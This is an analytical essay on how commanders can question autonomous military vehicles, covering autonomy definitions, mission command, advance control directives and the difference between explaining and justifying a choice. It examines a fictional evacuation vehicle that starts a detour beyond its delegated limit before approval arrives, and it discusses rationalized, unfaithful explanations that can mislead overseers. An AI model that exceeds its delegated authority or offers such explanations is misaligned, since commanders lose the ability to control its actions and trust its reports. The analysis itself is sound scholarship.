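# Asking an autonomous military vehicle to justify its choices: explanation, command and accountability

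## Autonomous military vehicles and the people who supervise them

A military robot drops a high-priority goal mid-mission to pursue another, and its commander asks it to justify the change. To reply, the robot would need to be able to report its decisions and answer questions about its reasons. Pat Langley and colleagues, computer scientists who study autonomous agents, named this ability explainable agency.

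An autonomous military vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot, boat or submersible that does at least part of its work without a person steering it. Many are unarmed and only scout or haul supplies. The commander sets the mission and holds authority and responsibility for it, while the operator supervises the vehicle through its interface. In a small unit, one soldier may do both jobs. Whether the commander in the example can get a true and understandable answer in time to use it depends first on how much of the choice the robot made.

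### What "fully autonomous" means

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that no accepted standard or benchmark settles whether a given weapon is fully autonomous, and that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. The term becomes usable when it refers to a specific function. A vehicle is fully autonomous in navigation if, once activated, it can choose and follow its routes without further human intervention, even if a person chooses every target.

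Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's quadcopter strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, combined human and machine decisions. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An investigator might therefore have to examine a drone to learn why it took a particular path, but would ask the operator why it attacked a particular row of aircraft.

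A weapon can also choose targets autonomously without sophisticated AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its choices need little explanation because they depend on whether a signal fits a target profile.

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case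 that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms. A scouting robot that abandons one goal for another falls outside it, however much the robot decides for itself.

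The 2023 directive may since have been updated. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, making the deadline 3 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Whether the Pentagon met that deadline is unconfirmed, so the 2023 definitions are the ones to use for now.

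The following day, 4 September 2026, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted by consensus a report that characterizes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This wording is one proposed element of an instrument still under discussion in the treaty talks, and is not yet binding. In one respect it is narrower than the definition in the Pentagon's directive, which also covers non-lethal force.

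The definition may be very wide in other respects. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this wording excluded equipment such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The group's Chair maintained that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the nodes that spot, validate and attack a target can all change from one engagement to the next, so it may not be possible to fix in advance which parts make up the weapon. This creates a practical difficulty for commanders as well as a legal one, because the vehicle that fired may hold no record of why the network picked that target.

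### How much the person does

Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of decisions. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief gives the usual three categories. With a human in the loop, the system applies force only when a person authorizes it. A human on the loop supervises the system and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorizes, supervises or intervenes. Outlook India (2026) cautions that these are not universally agreed legal classifications. It also helps to distinguish remote control from approval, because a remotely controlled machine makes hardly any choices of its own to explain.

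Ukraine's armed ground robots are a recent case of remote control. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025 they held front-line positions for 45 days, with people controlling them from safe locations and reloads every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare. Their claim is about endurance, and nobody in the account says the robots chose anything, so it gives no evidence of autonomy. If a robot fired at the wrong thing, its operator would be the person to ask for an explanation.

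When a human must approve each action, a person makes the decision and the machine carries it out. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones for use against Shahed-type attack drones. The operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor can then guide itself to the target and attack it. Outlook India reported this description, but it comes from the ministry, which has some reason to stress both the sophistication of its equipment and the human's role in using it.

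Under supervision with a veto, the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts Ukraine's Octopus interceptor in this class because it can destroy Russian drones in mid-air without a person approving each intercept. The ministry's interceptors do a similar job against similar targets, but they wait for a command. The article is the only evidence for the classification, and it is doubtful how real the veto is, since the article's argument for such systems is that they fire within fractions of a second.

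Russia's V2U is the usual example of a vehicle with no supervision. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. According to Just Security, it can "reportedly" perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved, even where jamming prevents radio control. Much of this information comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Even if the V2U has this capability, that would not show that it chose the target in any particular strike.

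The same hardware can move between these classes when its orders change. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone carries out the whole mission cycle. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every target, which counts as approval. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity and the choice to let it act alone. The UN group's wording is based on capability, so read literally, it might class the Altius as a lethal autonomous weapon even in a unit that never lets it pick a target.

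Official statements about human supervision are not a reliable guide to the policy. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official maintains that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the pre-2023 version did not require it either and never used the phrase "in the loop". The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems from that review, including those that target equipment, not people, to defend bases and crewed vehicles against saturation attacks.

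American practice may also be shifting. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to the report, the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, but envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person monitoring would then have to find out why an action began, which a person who initiates it already knows.

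### Who asks, and when

The robot's commander could have asked the question before, during or after the mission. Before the mission, the commander can only ask what the robot would do, such as which goal it would give up if it could not reach both. The commander still has time to read a long answer and change the orders. But the answer covers only the circumstances somebody thought to ask about, and a robot may well switch goals because of something nobody foresaw.

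During the mission, the vehicle's answer can still change the outcome, because someone can order it back to its original goal. But the operator has other information on the screen to attend to, and the enemy may have jammed the link. After the mission there is time for a thorough answer, but it can only improve the next mission. It also depends on what the vehicle recorded and whether the vehicle survived. A loitering munition that hits its target destroys its onboard records, leaving only what it has already transmitted.

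People want different things from an autonomous vehicle's explanation of its choices. An operator in mid-mission mostly wants to know whether to intervene. The 2023 directive requires an armed system's interface to show which actions the system will perform and give feedback on its status, but not to show why it chose those actions. Elsewhere, the directive asks for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel", which means that people must be able to explain the weapon but does not require it to explain itself.

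A commander, who may have several vehicles and human units to think about, may never look at that interface. The commander wants to know whether the change of goal served the purpose of the operation and whether to trust the robot with the next one. Sensor readings are of little use for answering these questions, so the explanation has to refer to the orders.

Investigators are the last to need an explanation. Accident boards, military lawyers and courts must establish what happened and who, if anyone, was at fault. They have the least reason to take anyone's word, because the commander, the operator and the manufacturer all have an interest in the result. Investigators may also belong to the opposing side. After a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Ukrainian specialists had only the wreckage to examine. According to Outlook India's summary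 of a *New York Times* investigation, they identified an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to have picked out the target, probably propane tanks, by visual recognition after human operators had directed the drone to the site. Russia has not publicly confirmed this account.

Sometimes investigators cannot even determine whether a machine made the choice. According to a 2021 UN report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, was used without a data link to an operator against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

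### Planners and learned policies

The explanation a robot can give any of these people depends on the kind of software that made the choice. A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions and picks the one that scores best. It holds a model of the situation, a list of the actions open to the vehicle with their conditions and effects, and a set of goals, often with a number for the value of each. Suppose goal A is worth 10 points, less 3 for the journey, goal B is worth 6, less 2 for the journey, and the robot has fuel for only one of them. A scores 7 and B scores 4, so the robot sets off for A. Then it detects that a bridge is down, and the detour raises the deduction for A to 9. A now scores 1 and B still scores 4, so the robot drops its high-priority goal. The software holds every item in that reasoning explicitly, including the rejected alternative. A program can read these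 items out, or rerun the search with the bridge intact to check that the bridge made the difference. This account of why the robot turned remains correct even if the sensor was wrong and the bridge is standing.

A learned policy is a neural network that engineers have trained to turn sensor input into action. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers may train it by trial and error, adjusting the values so that rewarded actions become more likely, or by having it imitate recordings of human drivers or pilots. In use, it turns camera images and other readings into a steering command many times a second. If such a network had controlled the robot, the change of goal would have been a change in the output as the input changed. The network may contain nothing that an engineer could read as a list of goals, a score for the detour or a rejected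 alternative. To explain a choice, engineers can cover part of the camera image and see whether the robot still turns, or train a second system to put reasons into words. Both methods produce the explanation separately from the choice, so engineers need evidence that it matches what the network computed.

Vehicles can combine the two, with a trained network to label the objects in the camera image and a planner to decide how to respond. If the network mislabels a tractor on a bridge as an armoured vehicle, a commander who asks why the vehicle left its route may get an exact answer from the planner, that an armoured vehicle was blocking the bridge, but no explanation of the network's mistake.

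## Commanding a machine by stating intent and limits

A commander will judge a vehicle's choices against its orders, whatever software it runs. If the orders fixed every turn of a route, a vehicle that left the route made an error, and the commander needs to know only what failed. If the orders stated a purpose and left the route open, the commander has to find out whether the vehicle's choice served that purpose. Armies have long given people such open orders, and some researchers now want to give them to machines.

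### Command, control and mission command

The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* defines command and control as one activity, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces under him or her. The Australian Defence Force separates the two. Hepworth and colleagues report that its doctrine gives command five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and mostly concerns execution, meaning authority over part of a subordinate organisation's activities, including responsibility for carrying out orders. SCSP (2024), an American think tank, also treats command as an authority and control as the means of exercising it, and holds that command authority cannot pass to a machine. On this account, a vehicle that picks its own route takes over some control,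 but a person still commands it.

Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. The approach goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, and NATO has since adopted it. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army bases it on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

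Suppose a captain orders a platoon to hold a bridge until dawn so that a convoy can cross. The commander's intent covers the purpose (getting the convoy across), the broad method and the situation the captain wants at the end. The mission order tells the lieutenant what to achieve and lets her decide where to place the machine guns. If a flood diverts the convoy to a ford two kilometres away and she moves her platoon there, she shows disciplined initiative, because she departs from the literal order to achieve its purpose. Leaving the bridge to chase a retreating patrol would be undisciplined initiative. The captain has to accept some risk that she will judge wrongly, and she has to trust the captain to back her if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

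A back-brief lets the captain check her understanding before anyone acts on it. In US Army practice it can happen twice. Right after receiving the orders, subordinates repeat what the commander wants and why, so that anything they misheard can be corrected. Once they have a plan, they explain how they mean to carry out the orders, so that the commander can spot a plan that would satisfy the words of the order but miss its purpose.

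### Ships and aircraft that must have a commander

Command also affects the legal status of ships and aircraft. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command. The 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare require a commissioned or enlisted member of the armed forces to command a military aircraft, and Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja, in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, treat this requirement as customary law. Status as a warship or military aircraft carries belligerent rights, above all the right to engage in hostilities. If a vessel became so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commanded it, it would cease to be a warship.

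The commander does not have to be on board. Remote control raises little difficulty because an operator directs the craft's movements. A preprogrammed craft is arguably under command too, because military personnel wrote the instructions that limit what it does. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark count preprogrammed or automated craft as military aircraft, but Massingham and colleagues found no state that had extended its definition of a warship in the same way. They leave open whether a craft that learns from its surroundings would still qualify if a member of the armed forces had supervised the learning.

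The definitions do not cover ground robots. But to prove that an officer was in command of an uncrewed submarine or aircraft, a state would presumably have to produce the orders and limits the officer had set.

### The case for command instead of control

Debate about autonomous weapons has mostly used the term meaningful human control, the demand that a person understand a weapon well enough, and be able to intervene enough, to direct its use of force. It has no agreed definition, and the UN's expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Drawing on earlier surveys, Hepworth and colleagues find four elements that recur:

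- The people using the system have the training and information to make sound decisions about it.
- They can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
- Designers have tested the system until it behaves predictably and reliably.
- An accountability framework covers its whole life, from design to disposal.

They instead propose meaningful human command, under which people direct autonomous systems through stated intent and delegated limits, without continuous supervision. They think it paradoxical to deploy a vehicle for its autonomy and then restrict that autonomy so that someone can supervise it. A supervisor needs a constant data link, which an enemy can jam. The supervisor also needs time to understand each decision, which sacrifices the speed that armies want from autonomy. Militaries already assign responsibility through the chain of command, including for actions that no superior watched,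 and international law has its own doctrine of command responsibility for subordinates' crimes.

These arguments work best against control in the narrow sense of live supervision. Only the ability to intervene depends on a link during the mission. Hepworth and colleagues keep training, testing and accountability, which apply equally well to a vehicle that is out of contact. They also call for extensive communication, including a message in which the robot acknowledges the intent and sets out its initial plan. In practice, their proposal moves much of the human judgement to before the vehicle sets off, so the commander has to ask the most useful questions earlier too.

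Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer writing in The Strategy Bridge, suggests that commanders could set limits for armed robots by adapting air-defence orders. Under "weapons hold", a robot may fire only if someone has fired on it. Under "weapons tight", it may also fire at a target it has positively identified as an enemy, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not identified as friendly. Changing the setting from "tight" to "free" would therefore make an unidentified vehicle a legitimate target for the robot. The commander would choose a setting to suit the mission and the number of civilians nearby. To judge why a robot fired, a commander would have to know which setting applied at that moment.

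### A casualty evacuation, step by step

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional medical mission by a ground vehicle whose abilities are also fictional. A loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Surface-to-air threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander tells one of the unit's uncrewed ground vehicles, aloud and in ordinary language, to take the casualty to a field hospital.

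The vehicle offers three routes. A direct route over open ground is fastest but has the highest risk of detection, and might draw fire onto the rest of the unit. A route under tree cover has a moderate risk of detection, but debris could block it. The best-hidden route is steep and narrow and might drain the vehicle's energy. The commander sees the estimated journey time and chances of detection and mechanical failure for each route. After testing some trade-offs, such as how speed affects detection, the commander picks the wooded route.

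At this stage the commander in the story has time to ask why the vehicle rates the routes as it does. Debris is a known danger on the wooded route, so an obvious question is which detours exist and how long each would take, but the commander does not ask.

Under the order, the vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed and report at once if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. If deviating from the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle responds with a back-brief confirming the mission, route and main constraints.

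The back-brief was the best opportunity to ask what the vehicle would do if it needed a longer detour and could not contact the commander. Repeating the constraints does not show what it would do. A lieutenant who restates an order in her own words gives some evidence that she has understood it, but a machine can reproduce the text of an order without having interpreted it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that studies of shared understanding between people and robots have measured only the human side, and that nobody has properly defined the machine's side. Asking the vehicle about hypothetical cases would be a better test than having it recite its orders.

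The trail is drier than expected, and the vehicle throws up dust. It slows, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey time, and reports that it is "reducing speed to maintain concealment with elevated signature". The commander agrees. The message is a good model for a mid-mission explanation because it is short and connects the action to a priority in the order. The commander could still ask whether slowing has reduced the dust and whether the lost time counts towards the 5%.

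Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The vehicle reports that it needs a detour to stay hidden, that the detour adds 7% and increases the mechanical risk, and that the casualty is stable. The message does not get through, as often happens in real operations. The vehicle sends a second message saying it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead immediately, and it starts the detour. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway round and replies with approval.

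By then, the commander's questions can affect only the rest of the detour. The commander could ask whether the vehicle can still turn back, and whether there was a shorter but more exposed way round. When the vehicle reviews the mission after delivering the casualty, the commander could ask how long it waited for a reply and what it would have done if the casualty's condition had worsened.

### Whether the vehicle broke its orders

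Taken literally, the order does not limit delay. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander of a detour that adds more than 5%, which the vehicle tried to do before setting off. It does not require the vehicle to wait for a reply. On this reading, the only fault is that the notification arrived late because of the dead zone.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority. They put the slowdown for dust within the vehicle's "delegation limit" and call the detour "originally unapproved", and their commander notes that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold. The words "with a recommendation" somewhat support this reading, because people usually make recommendations to someone who still has to decide. If this reading is correct, the vehicle exceeded its authority when it started the detour. The later approval shows that the commander was content with the choice,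 but it came too late to authorize the vehicle to begin.

They defend the vehicle by appealing to the commander's intent. The commander wanted to save the soldier, keep the vehicle hidden and avoid delay, and the detour served those aims when nobody was available to consult. This defence is reasonable, since waiting for a reply would also have taken time. The story gives no journey time, but on a one-hour trip 5% is three minutes and 7% is a little over four.

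However, nothing in the order allowed the vehicle to relax its limits if it lost contact. In the story, it relaxes them by switching to a failsafe mode, which its designers must have built in and which the commander may not have had in mind. If the vehicle had to justify the detour, it could therefore cite the wording of the order, the commander's intent or the failsafe rule. The commander would want to know which one actually produced the choice.

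It is also unclear which delays count towards the 5% threshold. The threshold applies to deviations from the route, so the slowdown for dust may not count. If it does, and the detour's 7% comes on top, the total delay is 9 to 10%. The detour was over the threshold either way, but if it had added only 4%, the duty to notify would have depended on whether the vehicle counted the dust delay. A better order would have required the vehicle to count all delay since departure, get approval for anything over 5% and, if no reply came within two minutes, take the best-hidden detour that added no more than 10%.

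### Which principles fit a machine

Hepworth and colleagues use the evacuation to revise an assessment by the security scholar Bunker in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). Bunker held that mission command is meant only for command between humans. He judged whether each of its seven principles could apply to a machine.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
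|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, explains the reasoning behind the earlier answers. Competence and risk acceptance suit machines because software can calculate them. Machines can share an understanding of a problem's logic but not of its moral side. They can follow intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative only where the problem has a clear mathematical form, and they fall further behind people as the battlefield becomes more complex. Trust is not possible because it is emotional and grows out of shared experience.

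In the 2026 assessment, Hepworth and colleagues change four answers to yes, two of them with qualifications. They leave mutual trust at no because, they argue, a commander can develop confidence in a vehicle but the vehicle cannot trust the commander. They base the changes partly on the considerable advances in AI since 2020. The evacuation adds little support, because it is a story they wrote in which the vehicle interprets its commander's intent correctly, which is no evidence that a real vehicle would.

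The two assessments also concern different machines. An armed robot may need moral understanding to decide whether to fire at someone, while an evacuation vehicle needs much less of it to find a way round a tree. Someone could consistently answer "yes" for the evacuation vehicle and "partly" for an armed robot. But Hepworth and colleagues want their model to cover all military uses of AI, including weapons, and they would need a harder example for that.

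### Initiative without a shared culture

One objection to commanding machines this way is that they lack the professional culture and trust that discipline human initiative. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) cite a definition of *Auftragstaktik* as "a cultural philosophy of military professionalism". According to The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019), leaders and their teams gain or lose trust in their daily dealings, and this alone can make mission command work well in one unit and badly in another. The lieutenant at the bridge has trained with her captain and has seen what the captain means by an order. She can draw on that experience when the order does not cover a situation, whereas a vehicle has only what its designers and commanders have given it.

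Hepworth and colleagues accept the difference and propose other sources for the discipline. Because it may be impossible to predict everything a machine will do, they want designers to build in constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and doctrinal considerations behind the commander's own decisions. Commanders would also train with the machines to learn the machines' limits. To put a commander's intent into a form software can use, they suggest Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for teams of people and machines that can represent roles, constraints and justifications.

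Training would also protect soldiers from reading human motives into a machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers might think it had bonded with him. A true explanation of its behaviour would correct that mistake, which could lead them to badly misjudge where the vehicle would go if they relied on its loyalty in a fight.

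This reply is convincing for limits that designers can write down, but less so for deciding when the vehicle should override a limit, which it had to work out in the dead zone. Shared culture does not guarantee good judgement in people either. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, the general in charge of the army's training and doctrine admitted that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere". A vehicle that reliably followed a clear rule might be easier to command than an officer who suspected the army did not really want initiative.

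### Advance control directives

Another approach requires much less initiative from the machine. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" to this debate in a chapter of that name. Devitt (2023) models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In an advance control directive, commanders would similarly record what they want a machine to do when they cannot intervene because it acts too fast, acts too rarely for anyone to keep paying attention, or is out of contact.

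The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would work through simulations at a speed people can follow, slowed down for a cyber-defence system or sped up for an underwater vehicle that does little for long stretches. The directive would describe what the machine can do and in what conditions, authorize particular missions and actions, and record the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander and specify what records the machine must keep. Devitt's examples of less controversial uses are robots searching tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, but does not argue that such weapons are justified.

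An advance control directive differs from mission command when something unexpected happens. The evacuation vehicle relaxed a limit to serve its commander's purpose, but a machine under a directive could take only the actions its commander had authorized. To compensate, the directive would list many more options than orders to people do. For the evacuation vehicle to take the 7% detour on clear authority, the directive would have needed an entry for a blocked track with no radio contact. Otherwise, the vehicle would have had to fall back on some other authorized action, which might have meant waiting beside the tree with a casualty who needed surgery.

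Experience in medicine suggests that such gaps would be common. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that care directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter, though they have helped some patients, such as people with dementia. Clinical conditions change quickly, and patients struggle to foresee the choices that will arise. She answers that planners can restrict a machine to functions for which they can foresee acceptable behaviour. This seems more realistic for a torpedo in open water than for a vehicle crossing a battlefield. Relatives and doctors can also interpret a care directive at the bedside, whereas a vehicle out of contact would have to interpret its own instructions.

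A care directive loses validity if the patient signed it on misleading or insufficient information, and Devitt applies the same test to a commander's consent. If someone gave a commander only part of the facts to serve an agenda, the commander could not bear full moral responsibility for what the machine did. Commanders therefore have good reason to question the engineers about the vehicle's weaknesses before signing, as well as questioning the vehicle itself.

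After a mission, investigators could compare the vehicle's log with the directive to see which entry it had applied and whether the conditions for that entry held. Devitt expects this to make incidents explainable "to some degree", but not where the machine's behaviour emerged in ways nobody had specified. If the log and the directive matched, investigators would know only that the vehicle had permission for what it did. It might have taken an authorized detour because it misidentified a shadow as a fallen tree. Investigators would have to examine the sensor data to find that out.

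## The difference between explaining a choice and justifying it

A commander who asks a vehicle "why did you do that?" may want to know what caused the choice or whether the orders allowed it. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, use "explain" and "justify" almost interchangeably. They expect a commander to "request justification" when a robot drops a high-priority goal, but most of the abilities they list, such as reporting the alternatives the robot considered, would only explain the choice.

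### Four answers to the same question

Suppose an unarmed scout vehicle has orders to watch a road junction from a hillside until 18:00. It may leave its post only to keep a rocket launcher in sight. At 14:10 a covered truck drives through the junction, and the vehicle follows it for three kilometres. The commander asks why.

One answer describes the mechanism. The vehicle's image-recognition network gave the truck a score of 0.83 for "rocket launcher", above the label's threshold of 0.80, and the planner then rated following it higher than staying. An engineer could add detail down to the voltages in the camera.

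Another answer is that the vehicle had the task of tracking launchers and took the truck for one. This answer refers to goals and beliefs, but it does not imply that the vehicle has a mind, because a "belief" here is an entry in the software's model of the situation and a "goal" is an item on its task list. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett separates these two answers by dividing "why?" into "how come?" and "what for?" Physics explains how planets came to be round, but their roundness has no purpose, whereas a designer had a reason to make ball bearings round.

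A justification refers to a standard that applied to the act, in this case the order that allowed the vehicle to leave its post to track a launcher.

A rationalization is a reason that a person or program makes up after a choice and that played no part in it. Suppose a language model writes the mission report from the log and the orders, and adds that the truck had turned off the main road to avoid being seen. That could be a sensible reason to follow a truck, but the software that chose the pursuit never registered the turn. Readers cannot recognize a rationalization from its wording, because it can cite a mechanism, a goal or a rule. Someone has to check the stated reason against what actually produced the choice.

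Philosophers draw similar distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but the supposed infidelity itself motivates him, and nothing justifies what he does. Similarly, if the truck the scout pursued was harmless, "it was a launcher" is false, but "the software had labelled it a launcher" is true and explains the pursuit.

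### True explanations that justify nothing

Suppose the truck belonged to a baker, and a fault in the thermal camera made the truck's engine look like a launcher's. The commander can have a complete and true explanation of the pursuit, but the order would not justify it, because it allowed the vehicle to follow launchers and there was no launcher. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013) makes the same point about software agents that owe each other goods. An agent that fails to deliver can give its creditor a true account of what happened without justifying the failure. Citing an emergency could justify it, because "emergency" is a normative concept that bears on what the agent was obliged to do.

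One could reply that the vehicle acted correctly on the information it had. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example in which a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks the same. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because reasons depend on the facts. Perspectivists think he does have a reason, because his belief that it is gin and tonic is reasonable, though false. On their view, the commander would need to know whether anyone had cause to doubt the camera. If it had failed a check that morning and somebody sent the vehicle out anyway, perspectivists would have trouble defending the pursuit too, and the commander would next question the person who sent it out.

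An act can also be justified when the stated reason for it is not the real one. Suppose the truck really was a launcher, and the vehicle reports that it followed the truck because it had identified one. The log shows that the network had labelled the truck a civilian lorry, and that a programming error made the vehicle follow any large object crossing the centre of the image. An objectivist would call the pursuit justified because it was within the order, but the reported identification did not cause it. Similarly, a government might tax sugary drinks because ministers own shares in a low-sugar brand, even though the tax is a good idea because it reduces child obesity.

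The commander may be pleased to have found a launcher, but the next large object to cross the image may be a bus. A justification covers only this pursuit. To predict what the vehicle will pursue next, the commander needs to know what actually caused it to pursue the launcher.

### "Why this rather than that?"

The commander's question is also incomplete. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation and concluded that people generally ask why something happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". If Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

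The scout's pursuit therefore needs a different answer for each foil:

| Why did the vehicle follow the truck... | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| rather than stay at its post? | Its planner ranked tracking a launcher above watching the junction. |
| rather than report it by radio and stay? | Its task list gave continuous tracking a higher value than a single report. |
| rather than follow the tanker that passed at 13:40? | The tanker scored only 0.35 for "rocket launcher". |
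| at 14:10, rather than at noon, when the same truck passed? | At noon a bus hid most of the truck from the camera. |

"It identified a launcher" would reasonably answer the question about staying at the post, but not the one about the radio, because identifying a launcher is an equally good reason to report it. Under Lipton's rule, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies to AI, the answer should cite something that differs between the fact and the foil.

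Asking why the vehicle made one choice rather than a specific alternative, called the foil, helps a busy operator because the answer can be shorter, leaving out everything the two cases have in common. The foil also shows what the questioner has not understood. But people often leave it unstated, and while other people can usually infer it from tone and context, software may have to guess or ask. Treating "why did you follow it?" as "why did you follow it rather than not follow it?" does not help much, because Lipton shows that the answer would have to include all the causes.

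Some philosophers think the theory is overstated. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil and must be answered with an unbroken chain of causes over time. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special one. The disagreement has some practical importance here because a commander who expected the vehicle to stay put has a foil in mind, while an accident board probably wants the whole chain, including causes that nobody thought to ask about.

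Contrastive questions are also easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which ask what small change in the input would have changed the outcome. One counterfactual answer is that the vehicle would have stayed if the truck had scored 0.79. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. When there are several, an answer about the threshold may not explain why the vehicle chose pursuit over a radio report. Software that answers contrastive questions needs some record or model of the alternatives.

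Justifications, like explanations, depend on the foil. The order permitted the vehicle either to leave its post to track a launcher or to stay. It therefore justifies the pursuit against a charge of disobedience, but it doesn't show that following the launcher was better than using the radio. To judge that, the commander would have to consider the purpose of the mission.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

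An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the choice, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse these properties and that doing so is dangerous. They use the example of a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least have prompted the judge to ask more questions.

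A person cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the program well enough to judge would not need an explanation. An explanation that helps users make better decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-reading program that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though every explanation is false.

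This is a problem for some of the tests that Langley and colleagues propose for explainable agents. Asking people to rate how clear and suitable the answers are, and how far they trust the agent, measures plausibility. A better test on their list is whether people can predict what the agent will do in future, because an explanation that misidentifies the cause should eventually lead to wrong predictions. For instance, a commander who believed the scout's false report would expect the scout to ignore buses.

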